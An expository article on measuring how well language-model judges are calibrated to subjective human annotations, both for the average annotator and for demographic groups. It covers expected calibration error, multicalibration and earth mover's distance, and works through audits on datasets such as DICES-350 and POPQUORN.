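# Calibrating Language Models to Subjective Judgements: The Average Annotator and Each Group of Annotators

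## What is calibration when people disagree?

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often its predictions are true. Language models now label text for offensiveness, politeness and safety. Human judgements are the only thing to check these predictions against, and people disagree. A model can closely match the average judgement and still mispredict how a smaller group of people judges the same texts.

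In one exchange from a safety dataset, a user asked a chatbot for a joke about white people. The chatbot replied that it couldn't find a good one and asked whether the user had one. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) report in *Annotation alignment* that 47.3% of 112 people rated this reply unsafe. About a third of the 112 found it biased and 22% found it harmful, with some giving both reasons. GPT-4 rated the same reply 1 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe).

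An annotator (many papers say "rater") is a person who assigns a label or rating to a text. Rating the joke reply is a subjective task, meaning that competent annotators can disagree without either being wrong. A text's label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each possible label, here 47.3% unsafe and 52.7% safe, counting undecided responses as safe. Dataset builders usually reduce this distribution to one aggregate label per text. A majority vote labels the joke reply "safe", although the result would have reversed if four people had changed their minds. Averaging keeps more of the information, but the average may not match any annotator's opinion, as when ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 average 2.6.

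An LLM judge is a large language model that takes the place of a human annotator. LLM judges screen posts for social media platforms, score chatbots' answers in safety tests, label data for training other models, and code texts for social scientists. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more of its content enforcement to advanced AI systems. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June, and that Meta wanted 90% by the end of the year. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the things LLMs handle badly.

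Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta as saying that, in its tests, newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, while employees complain that the systems miss nuance. To count mistakes, someone must first decide the correct label for each post. That is easy enough when a written rule settles the case, but when reviewers would disagree about whether a post is hateful, the count depends on whose judgement was used as the correct label.

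### Expected calibration error

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains ordinary calibration with a weather forecast. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. The same idea applies to a text classifier, which assigns a probability to every possible label and predicts the label with the highest probability. That highest probability is its confidence. The classifier is calibrated if its prediction is correct on 70% of the texts where its confidence is 0.7, on 90% of those where it is 0.9, and so on for every confidence level.

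The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts all N predictions into M bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ one works out the accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions, and the average confidence. ECE is the average gap between the two, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

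Pavlovic's worked example has nine predictions and five bins. The top bin covers confidences from 0.8 to 1 and holds three predictions, at 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83. Two of them are correct, so the bin's accuracy is 0.67, which is 0.20 below its average confidence of 0.87. This gap is weighted by the bin's share of the predictions, three of nine, so it adds about 0.067 to the ECE. Two other bins add 0.028 and 0.010, and the remaining two are empty, so the ECE is about 0.104.

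A model can have a low ECE without being informative. If seven pictures out of ten show a cat, a model that answers "cat, 0.7" every time has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish between the pictures. ECE also depends on the number and width of the bins.

### When the reference is a majority label

ECE requires each prediction to be either right or wrong. On subjective tasks, researchers have often treated the majority label as the right answer, but *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that ECE does not work when they do this.

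If 60% of annotators call each of 100 comments offensive, the majority label is "offensive" for all 100. A model that outputs 0.6 for every comment matches the share of annotators exactly. Measured against the majority label, however, its accuracy is 1.0 and its confidence is 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4 and it counts as badly underconfident. A second model that outputs 0.99 for every comment has an ECE of 0.01, although 40% of annotators disagree with it each time. A model that always predicts "offensive" would have to output 1.0 for every comment to reach an ECE of zero.

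Baan and colleagues confirmed the effect on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Annotators decide whether the first sentence of a pair supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The dataset's builders chose pairs on which no answer had won more than three votes out of five, then collected 100 new votes on each. Baan and colleagues scored an "oracle" that outputs the recorded vote shares, so no model could describe these annotators better. The oracle's ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier that predicted the majority answer only 74% of the time, had a lower, and therefore better, ECE of 0.14.

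The old measure is suitable if one only wants to know how often a model's label will match a majority vote. For that purpose, 0.6 is too low, since the majority labels every one of the 100 comments "offensive". But the measure doesn't show how many people would object to a comment, which is what one wants to know about a subjective task. Whether a platform should preserve such disagreement or settle it by vote is a policy question that can't be answered by measuring calibration.

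The alternative that Baan and colleagues propose is calibration to the human label distribution. A model is calibrated on a text x if, for every label c, its probability $f_c(x)$ equals the probability that a person would give x that label:

$$f_c(x) = \Pr(Y = c \mid X = x)$$

This applies to each text separately, so a model can no longer score well by answering "0.7" every time. To measure the error on one text, Baan and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares, then halve the sum. With two labels, this is the difference between the model's probability for one label and the share of annotators who chose it. On a comment that splits annotators 60 to 40, the model that outputs 0.6 has an error of zero and the model that outputs 0.99 has an error of 0.39, the reverse of their ranking under ECE. Baan and colleagues also suggest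 two looser measures. One compares only how evenly the two distributions spread over the labels, so a model that had 60 and 40 the wrong way round would get a perfect score. The other checks only whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as the annotators' votes do.

How much calibration improves depends on how it is measured. Temperature scaling, a standard fix, divides a model's raw scores by one constant before converting them into probabilities. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between the model's probabilities and the actual vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made very large errors on fewer texts, but it also matched people almost exactly on fewer texts.

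Calibrating to the label distribution takes many annotators, because the true distribution can only be estimated from a sample. If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, the share among 100 randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With nine annotators, the standard error is about 16 points, so a model that predicts the true share exactly could still look far off on any single text. The labels also include careless clicks, which are hard to distinguish from sincere disagreement.

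### Everyone pooled, or each group

Baan and colleagues assume that all annotators draw their labels for a given text from one shared distribution. Suppose instead that 80% of annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that 55% of A and 80% of B call a certain comment offensive. The pooled share is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.60. Aggregate calibration is agreement between a model's probabilities and the pooled judgements of all annotators, so a model that outputs 0.6 is calibrated in this sense for this comment. Per-group calibration is agreement between a model's probabilities for a group and that group's judgements. An output of 0.6 is 5 percentage points too high for A and 20 too low for B.

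The distance between a group's mean rating of a text and the mean rating of all annotators is the group deviation, +0.20 for B in this case. A group-blind model, which sees only the text and gives one prediction for everyone, has no way to express it. (Multicalibration is a stricter relative of per-group calibration that covers every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap.)

B is a minority group because it makes up a small share of the annotators. A minority opinion is the label that fewer annotators chose for a text, whichever group they belong to. In the example, the minority opinion is "not offensive". Of all annotators, 36% are members of group A who chose that label and 4% are members of group B who did, so nine in ten of the people who hold the minority opinion are in the majority group. A model could therefore get better at predicting minority opinions without getting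 any better at predicting how B labels texts.

Some studies use "minority" more broadly. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) divides one set of annotators by education into a "minority" of 171 and a "majority" of 85, so "minority" there can't mean the smaller group.

### DICES-350 and POPQUORN

To check calibration for each group, researchers need datasets that record who gave each label. Two such datasets, DICES-350 and POPQUORN, differ in almost every way that matters for this check.

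| | DICES-350 | POPQUORN, offensiveness | POPQUORN, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 350 chatbot conversations | 1,500 Reddit comments | 3,718 emails |
| Annotators | 104 after exclusions | 262 | 506 |
| Ratings per text | 104 | 8.7 on average | 6.7 on average |
| Possible ratings | safe, unsure, unsafe | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Annotator pool | US, recruited for balance across race and age | matches the US population on sex, age and race | matches the US population on sex, age and race |

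The joke about white people comes from DICES-350. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) took its conversations from a larger collection in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Annotators judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of safety policy. An annotator's overall rating is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", and "unsure" if no answer is "yes" but at least one is "unsure". About a third of all ratings were "unsafe".

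Every annotator rated every conversation, which is rare and makes comparisons between groups much cleaner. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people and dropped 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Movva and colleagues used the same data but removed only 11 people, all of whom had disagreed with the majority on more than 80% of the conversations, leaving 112 annotators. Neither choice is obviously correct, since someone who keeps disagreeing with the majority may be careless or may be a sincere dissenter.

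The 104 who remained were 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial annotators. White annotators are about a quarter of the pool, far below their share of the US population, so the "average annotator" of DICES-350 is the average of a deliberately balanced group. Even with this many ratings, the groups are small, and a share of 60% among 21 people has a standard error of about 11 points. Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of those cases, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe".

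POPQUORN has many more texts and far fewer ratings per text. For it, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked annotators how offensive they found Reddit comments and how polite they would find emails from a colleague. The emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and other participants had rewritten well over half of them to sound more polite. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The distance that Baan and colleagues use ignores the order of ratings on a five-point scale, so if everyone chose 5, a model that puts all its weight on 4 does as badly as one that puts it all on 1. Comparing mean ratings avoids this problem but hides how spread out the ratings are.

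Pei and Jurgens found differences between groups that rated the same texts. In their regressions, Black annotators rated comments an estimated 0.29 points more offensive than white annotators did, and emails about 0.13 points more polite. Men and women did not differ measurably on offensiveness. These estimates are probably less certain than the published significance levels suggest, because the regressions adjust for differences between texts but not between individual annotators. Each person rated about 50 texts, so a few unusually strict people in a small group can count as hundreds of independent ratings.

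A similar doubt applies to another of their results. The Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier dataset, Ruddit. White annotators' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suggest that mostly white annotators produced the earlier scores. They may be right, but *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* counts only 65 members of racial minorities among the 262 offensiveness annotators. That leaves about two ratings per comment from all of those groups together, and averages over so few people would correlate less well with almost anything. Some later work uses even less of the data. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) keeps three randomly chosen ratings per text. POPQUORN can show that a group rates comments higher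 or lower on average over hundreds of texts, but seldom what that group thinks of any particular comment.

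## How can a model match the average and fail a minority group?

More ratings would measure each group's opinion of a comment more precisely, but a single prediction still couldn't match two groups that disagree. Suppose group A makes up 85% of annotators and group B 15%, and every annotator rates the same comment. If 20% of A and 70% of B call it offensive, the pooled rate is 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 27.5%. A model that outputs 0.275 has no aggregate error, but its prediction is 7.5 points too high for A and 42.5 points too low for B.

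To get the general rule, let w be A's share, a and b the two groups' rates, and m the pooled rate:

$$m = wa + (1-w)b$$

Subtracting a from m, and m from b, gives the two errors:

$$m - a = (1-w)(b-a), \qquad b - m = w(b-a)$$

If a model predicts the pooled average, its error for each group is the other group's share times the gap between the groups' rates. In the table, the rates stay at 20% and 70% and only B's share changes. The last column, $w(1-w)(b-a)^2$, is the squared error, averaged over all annotators, that the pooled prediction adds compared with predicting each group's own rate.

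| B's share | Pooled rate | Error for A (points) | Error for B (points) | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 25 | 25 | 0.063 |
| 30% | 35% | 15 | 35 | 0.053 |
| 15% | 27.5% | 7.5 | 42.5 | 0.032 |
| 5% | 22.5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 20.5% | 0.5 | 49.5 | 0.002 |

As B shrinks, the error for B nearly doubles, while its effect on the overall score almost disappears. Someone who compares models by their average error over all annotators is therefore least likely to notice the problem when B is smallest. Matching the pooled rate more closely can even increase the error for B. With B at 15%, a model that outputs 0.5 is 22.5 points off the pooled rate but only 20 points off B's rate. Replacing it with a model that matches the pooled rate exactly more than doubles the error for B.

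More training data doesn't remove this error. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) compares a model's squared error with that of the best prediction that uses both the input and the group, and splits the difference into three parts. Better training reduces the first, and a more flexible model reduces the second. The third is the variance between the groups' rates on the same input (the last column of the table). It remains as long as the input carries no information about the group.

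Their main conclusion, however, is that ordinary training often produces group calibration without special effort. They trained a simple model on records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out the group variable made the model only slightly less calibrated for each group. But those records describe the people whose income the model predicts, so the remaining details still contain much information about a person's group. In annotation, the input is a text, and the label comes from an annotator whom the text doesn't describe. Every annotator in DICES-350 rated every conversation, so a model can't infer an annotator's group from the conversation.

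Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on a group's calibration error, but it is loose for small groups. For squared error, the limit is twice the square root of the ratio of the model's added error to the group's share of annotators. If the added error is 0.01, the model can be off by at most 28 points on average for a group with half of the annotators, and by at most 89 points for a group with 5% of them.

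A model that misses a group this badly may still predict the group's judgement better than one of its members would. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports, from two datasets, that modern LLMs can consistently beat human annotators at predicting a subgroup's aggregate judgement, even when the annotators belong to the subgroup. Beating a single member is easy when the group is split, because one person's answer is then a poor estimate of the group's rate. A member of B can only answer "offensive" (1) or "not offensive" (0), and the typical (root mean square) distance of that answer from B's rate of 0.70 is 0.46. The pooled prediction of 0.275 is slightly closer, at 0.425 away, without using any information about B. The average of two members' answers is closer than either, with a typical error of 0.32.

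### What correlation leaves out

Researchers often report how well a model's ratings correlate with people's ratings over many texts. For each text x, B's mean rating b(x) is the pooled mean m(x) plus B's group deviation d(x):

$$b(x) = m(x) + d(x)$$

Suppose that, across texts, the pooled mean has a variance of 1, the deviation has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. A model that outputs m(x) exactly then has this correlation with B:

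$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,\, m+d)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(m)\,\mathrm{Var}(m+d)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 \times 1.25}} \approx 0.89$$

The model's output has zero correlation with d(x), so it is unrelated to what sets B apart, though most readers would take 0.89 as a sign that the model represents B well. B's deviations are also substantial, with a standard deviation half that of the pooled ratings. If B has 15% of the annotators, A's deviations must be much smaller to balance B's, and the model correlates with A at 0.996.

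Constant differences also don't affect correlation. If B rated every text a full point higher than before, the correlation would still be 0.89. Pei and Jurgens estimated an average difference of this kind, 0.29 points, between Black and white annotators, and a correlation wouldn't show it.

Having few ratings per text can also produce a figure of 0.89. This would happen if B agreed with everyone else on every text, but chance added a variance of 0.25 to B's observed means.

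The groups discussed so far share much of their judgement. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined two panels whose judgements have almost nothing in common. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. The largest LLM judge in the study, from the Qwen2.5 family, correlated with the experts' mean ratings at 0.55 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.04. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't clicking at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with the crowdworkers between 0.02 and 0.05.

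If the two panels had been merged into one score, with equal weights and equal variances, the judge's correlation with it would have been about 0.41. That would have suggested moderate agreement with people in general, even though the judge agreed with one panel and hardly at all with the other. However, the panels were not demographic groups, and they worked under different conditions. The experts saw one another's scores before a second round, while the crowdworkers rated once. Narayanan doesn't identify what caused the divergence or claim that either panel was right.

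Pooled agreement is also least informative on the texts that people dispute, which matter most here. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had an LLM label sentence pairs that five people had each labelled. Over all pairs, people agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, and the model agreed with the human majority at 0.72, so the model looked as good as a person. On the most disputed 16% of pairs, the figures were 0.04 for people and 0.37 for the model. On the pairs where all five people agreed, the figures were 1.00 for people and 0.83 for the model.

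The last comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since choosing unanimous pairs guarantees a human score of 1.00, and a sixth person would probably have scored lower too. The result for disputed pairs is more useful. When two people have given different labels, a third label can't lower the agreement, because at worst it matches neither of them. Elangovan and colleagues simulated a random labeller, which could also appear to match or beat human agreement when many items were disputed.

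### Multicalibration

Calibration within each group is a stricter test, because it compares the probabilities themselves with what the group's members said. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, defined multicalibration for predictions about individuals, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In annotation, the corresponding unit is one annotator's judgement of one text. Let Y be 1 if the annotator calls the text offensive, and let f(x) be the model's probability. The model is multicalibrated on a list of groups, within a tolerance α, if the following holds for every group g on the list and every score v that the model uses:

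$$\bigl|\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f(x) = v,\ \text{annotator in } g) - v\bigr| \le \alpha$$

Among the texts that the model scores at 0.3, about 30% of Black annotators' judgements should be "offensive". The same must hold for women, Black women and every other group on the list, at every score. Groups can overlap, so one judgement may count towards several conditions. The full definition exempts a fraction α of each group so that a few rare scores don't determine the result.

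A group-blind model is perfectly calibrated for group A if, for every score v it gives, A's mean judgement of the texts with that score is v. It is perfectly calibrated for group B as well only if B's mean judgement of the same texts is also v. So it can be perfectly calibrated for both groups only if their means are equal at every score it uses. If each group's mean may differ from v by up to α, the two means can differ by at most 2α.

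The groups in the opening example differ by 50 points, so any single score must be off by at least 25 points for one of them. A score of 0.45 is off by exactly 25 for both. Choosing it over 0.275 cuts B's error from 42.5 points to 25 but more than triples A's, and the average error over all annotators rises from about 13 points to 25. Whether 0.45 is the better choice depends on how much weight the minority group should have.

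Recalibration can make a model calibrated for every group only if each score goes with the same outcome rate in every group. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) calls this between-group calibration and distinguishes it from calibration within groups, since the score need not equal that rate. If half of group A and half of group B call the texts scored at 0.3 offensive, changing 0.3 to 0.5 makes the model calibrated for both. But if 20% of A and 70% of B do, no single replacement score works for both.

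*A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023) uses the term "agnostic multicalibration" for cases where the predictor has no access to group membership and a fully multicalibrated predictor may not exist. In such cases, choosing the predictor whose worst violation is smallest can spread the errors over more scores without making the predictions any more informative. In the paper's example, two groups give opposite labels to half of the inputs and random labels to the rest. The chosen predictor assigns several different scores to the disputed inputs, although nothing distinguishes them from one another.

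Multicalibration is still possible when the groups consist of texts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the known biases of LLM judges as a multicalibration problem, with groups based on the pair of answers being compared. It measures a group's bias as the largest gap, in any confidence band, between the judge's confidence and the rate at which people preferred the first answer. These groups can be identified from the judge's input, so algorithms can correct the judge's scores within each one. But a Reddit comment doesn't show the race of the annotator rating it, so for groups of annotators, someone has to supply the group along with the text.

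Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the tolerance to the error inside each group, but *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* points out that many later definitions first multiply that error by the group's share of the data. Under those definitions, a group that makes up 5% of the data could never fail a test with a tolerance of 0.05. Even if the model output 0 for every text and every member of the group called every text offensive, the error of 1 would count as only 0.05. Guaranteeing calibration inside such a group generally requires labels sampled from that group.

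*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) measured calibration by group on a subjective task, using DICES-990, a companion to DICES-350 with 990 conversations. It divided the annotators into 14 groups by characteristics such as gender, race, age and locality. For each group, it sorted a model's predictions into ten bins and fitted a line to the observed rates. For a calibrated model, the line has a slope of 1 and a bias of 0. A model trained only on majority labels had an average slope of 0.74, which means that it was overconfident, and an average bias of 0.09. Majority labels would damage aggregate calibration too, so these averages don't point to a problem with any one group. The variation between groups is stronger evidence of such a problem, because the standard deviation of the bias across the 14 groups was also 0.09, as large as the average.

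### Texts that divide the groups

Even a group-blind model calibrated for both groups can fail to identify the texts on which the groups disagree. Suppose there are 100 comments, 50 of each of two kinds, and group A again makes up 85% of the annotators.

| | Share of A saying "offensive" | Share of B saying "offensive" | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 comments of the first kind | 56% | 16% | 50% |
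| 50 comments of the second kind | 44% | 84% | 50% |
| All 100 comments | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model that outputs 0.5 for every comment matches the pooled label distribution on each one, so it has zero error even on Baan and colleagues' text-by-text measure. It is also calibrated for A and for B, since each group calls half of the comments offensive. But it is 34 points off for B on every comment. B clearly objects to the second kind of comment and not to the first, and the model gives both kinds the same score.

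*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that a calibrated prediction of 50% heads may mean that the coin is fair, or that the predictor can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the error in the second case grouping loss, where the "groups" are sets of inputs with the same score, not groups of people. The paper shows that even a perfectly calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can give scores far from the true probabilities.

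Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a case of this in real data. They used a predictor to estimate how likely each of a model's answers to computer security questions was to be correct. Among answers with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the predictor appeared well calibrated. However, only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average estimate was about 76% for both sets, so the opposite errors had cancelled out. Those questions had correct answers, but errors in predicting annotators' judgements can cancel in the same way. Revealing the split in the example with 100 comments requires comparing the model with B's judgements on each kind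 of comment separately, because adding more groups of annotators to the list won't show it.

### Equal means and earth mover's distance

Comparing group means text by text would reveal that split, but a mean can hide how a group's ratings are spread. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a study of prompts that specify whose judgement to give, gives the example of a POPQUORN comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness.

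| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of men at or below this rating | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of women at or below this rating | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Difference between the shares | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both groups have a mean of 2.5, or 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. The men all chose 2 or 3, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

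Earth mover's distance (EMD) measures such differences. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread along the scale, EMD is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps it moves. To turn the men's ratings into the women's, one moves half of the total one step down, from 2 to 1, and a quarter of it two steps up, from 3 to 5. The work is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0. For distributions p and q on a scale with K points, the formula adds up the differences in the last row of the table:

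$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Bigl|\sum_{j\le k}p_j - \sum_{j\le k}q_j\Bigr|$$

This gives 0.50 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.0 again. The largest possible value is K − 1, when one group puts everything on the lowest rating and the other puts everything on the highest. Dividing by that value and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity score between 0 and 1:

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1} = 1 - \frac{1.0}{4} = 0.75$$

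EMD also accounts for the order of the ratings, unlike the distance Baan and colleagues use. When everyone chooses 5, a model's similarity is 0.75 if it predicts 4 and 0 if it predicts 1.

However, high similarity scores are easy to get. A model that puts 20% on each of the five ratings, whatever the text, has a similarity of 0.85 with the four women, higher than the men have. Occhipinti and colleagues warn that a spread-out prediction tends to score better against spread-out ratings even when it doesn't fit the group any better, so they also check how often the model's most likely rating is the group's most common one.

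Small samples from two groups can have different distributions of ratings even when the groups themselves don't differ. If a population's ratings are spread evenly over the five points, the EMD between two random sets of four people will average about 0.95. The EMD of 1.0 between these men and women is therefore no evidence that men and women in general see the comment differently.

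## Do models agree with some groups more than others?

Four audits have reached conflicting answers. In each, researchers had LLMs label texts using prompts that mentioned no group, then compared the labels with those of annotators who had reported their race, gender or other characteristics. Two audits found that the models' labels were closer to those of white annotators than to those of Black annotators. One couldn't detect any difference between groups, and one concluded that under-representation is not a substantial concern. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and have since been superseded.

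### GPT-4 on DICES-350

Movva and colleagues had five models rate the 350 conversations in DICES-350: Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three versions of GPT (4o, 4 and 3.5). Each model rated the chatbot's last reply from 1 to 5, once straight away and once after writing an analysis. Because each annotator's overall rating was either safe or unsafe, Movva and colleagues converted the models' ratings to those two labels, usually counting 3 and above as unsafe. They then measured how well each model's labels correlated with the share of the 112 annotators who called the reply unsafe.

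GPT-4 did best, with a correlation of 0.59 with the average when it wrote an analysis first. The median annotator's correlation was 0.51, and GPT-4 did better than about 81% of individual annotators. But this was the best of ten combinations of model and prompt, and only two others, both using Llama, beat the median annotator.

The average of three randomly chosen annotators reached 0.72. Averaging helps because it cancels some of the noise in individual ratings. Let ρ be the typical correlation between two annotators' ratings, and r a model's correlation with the average of a very large number of people. The model's correlation with the average of only k people is then roughly

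$$r_k = r\,\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

The square root on its own gives the correlation between the average of k people and the average of everyone. For one person, this correlation is √ρ, so the median annotator's 0.51 implies that ρ is about 0.26. The formula gives 0.64 for two people and 0.72 for three, which matches the reported figure. By this measure, GPT-4's label was better than one annotator's but not as good as the average of two.

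Noise in the human average doesn't explain the rest of GPT-4's error, since the averages of two random halves of the annotators correlated at 0.95. Movva and colleagues read the conversations where GPT-4 and the majority disagreed. GPT-4 rated 27 replies safe that most annotators called unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given a harmless-looking answer. GPT-4 rated another 21 replies unsafe that most annotators called safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased statement that annotators didn't consider harmful, such as a flattering stereotype, or had responded neutrally to a hateful remark.

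Movva and colleagues split the annotators into ten groups by race and gender and correlated GPT-4's ratings with each group's average. Each group has about 11 members, so its average is noisier than the full pool's and should correlate less with any model's ratings. To account for this, Movva and colleagues shuffled the annotators' race and gender labels 5,000 times to see what correlations random groups of the same size would produce. The correlations for all ten real groups fell within the range that covered 99% of the random ones.

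But those ranges are wide. The range for Latina women was 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4's correlation with them would have had to differ from the midpoint by about 0.10 to fall outside it. Movva and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to show whether the groups differ in their agreement with GPT-4, Llama or Gemini. Halving the ranges would take roughly four times as many annotators in each group.

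The correlations between GPT-4's ratings and each individual annotator's had a standard deviation of 0.107 across the whole pool and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the ten groups. If race and gender largely determined how well GPT-4 matched a person, people within a group would differ much less than people in general. These figures therefore rule out a dominant effect of race and gender, but not a modest one. If the groups' average correlations differed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the typical standard deviation within a group would still be about 0.103, compared with 0.107 for the whole pool.

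Finally, Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two groups had rated each conversation as more unsafe, comparing white annotators with Black, Asian and Latine annotators in turn. Its answers had almost no correlation with the actual differences. This tests more directly whether the model can predict how groups deviate, but sampling error affects it too. If a third of people call a conversation unsafe and each group has about 25 people, the difference between two groups' shares has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If the real differences had a standard deviation of 5 points, even perfect predictions of them would correlate with the observed differences at only about 0.35. A correlation of that size would still have been easy to detect with 350 conversations. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 couldn't predict the differences well, though it might have predicted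 them slightly better than chance.

### The gap between white and Black annotators

Earlier studies disagreed about which groups models fit best. Sun and colleagues (2023) used POPQUORN and found the best fit with white people and women, while Santy and colleagues (2023) used a dataset called NLPositionality and found the best fit with Asian Americans. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns that held across five datasets of offensive language or hate speech, with about 220,000 annotations in total. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar 10.7B, a smaller open model.

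Agreement with a group is measured as the correlation between the model's ratings and the group's average rating of each post. Most differences between groups changed from one dataset to another. All three models agreed slightly more with women than with men in four datasets, and more with men in the fifth. GPT-4o mini and Gemini agreed slightly more with Hispanic annotators than with white ones in one dataset, and less in two others. Only the gap between white and Black annotators was in the same direction in every dataset. The table gives GPT-4o mini's correlations.

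| Dataset | White share of ratings | Black share of ratings | Correlation, white | Correlation, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 66% | 34% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 81% | 9% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| NLPositionality | 62% | 7% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 79% | 13% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 83% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.45 |

In every dataset, though, Black annotators supplied far fewer ratings than white annotators, which by itself lowers the correlation. On POPQUORN, a comment has about six ratings from white annotators and one from a Black annotator. Based on the Krippendorff's alpha that Pei and Jurgens reported, two annotators' offensiveness ratings correlate at about 0.29. Suppose that GPT-4o mini fits both groups equally well and that each comment has exactly one rating from a Black annotator. Given a correlation of 0.67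 with white annotators' averages, the formula above then predicts a correlation of 0.42 for Black annotators. If Black annotators' ratings are instead scattered at random, so that some comments have two or three, the prediction is about 0.47. The observed correlation was 0.42, so the difference in the number of ratings could account for most of the POPQUORN gap, and perhaps all of it.

Alipour and colleagues ran several statistical checks, but none of them compared groups of equal size. Their permutation test shows only that the models match nearly every group better than chance. Still, the number of ratings can't explain every result in the table. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, Hispanic annotators supplied only 7% of the ratings, yet GPT-4o mini's correlation with them was 0.61, compared with 0.45 for Black annotators. That corpus has only 280 annotators, so a few unusual people could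 have caused the difference.

Occhipinti and colleagues found that 23 open-weight models fitted white, college-educated annotators best. When they equalised the number of ratings per group, by keeping one random rating from each group for each text, the racial gaps shrank but remained in every model trained to follow instructions. This is the strongest evidence both that some gap is real and that published estimates overstate its size.

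Alipour and colleagues also examined individual ratings, where the number of ratings per group matters much less. They used a logistic regression to predict whether a model had chosen exactly the same label as each annotator, which happened about 60% of the time. With only the dataset and the annotator's gender and ethnicity as predictors, the coefficient for Black annotators with GPT-4o mini was −0.071 relative to white annotators. At 60% agreement, that means agreement was about 1.7 percentage points lower. For Asian annotators the coefficient was −0.175, or about 4 points lower, so Black annotators don't stand out in this analysis as they do in the correlations.

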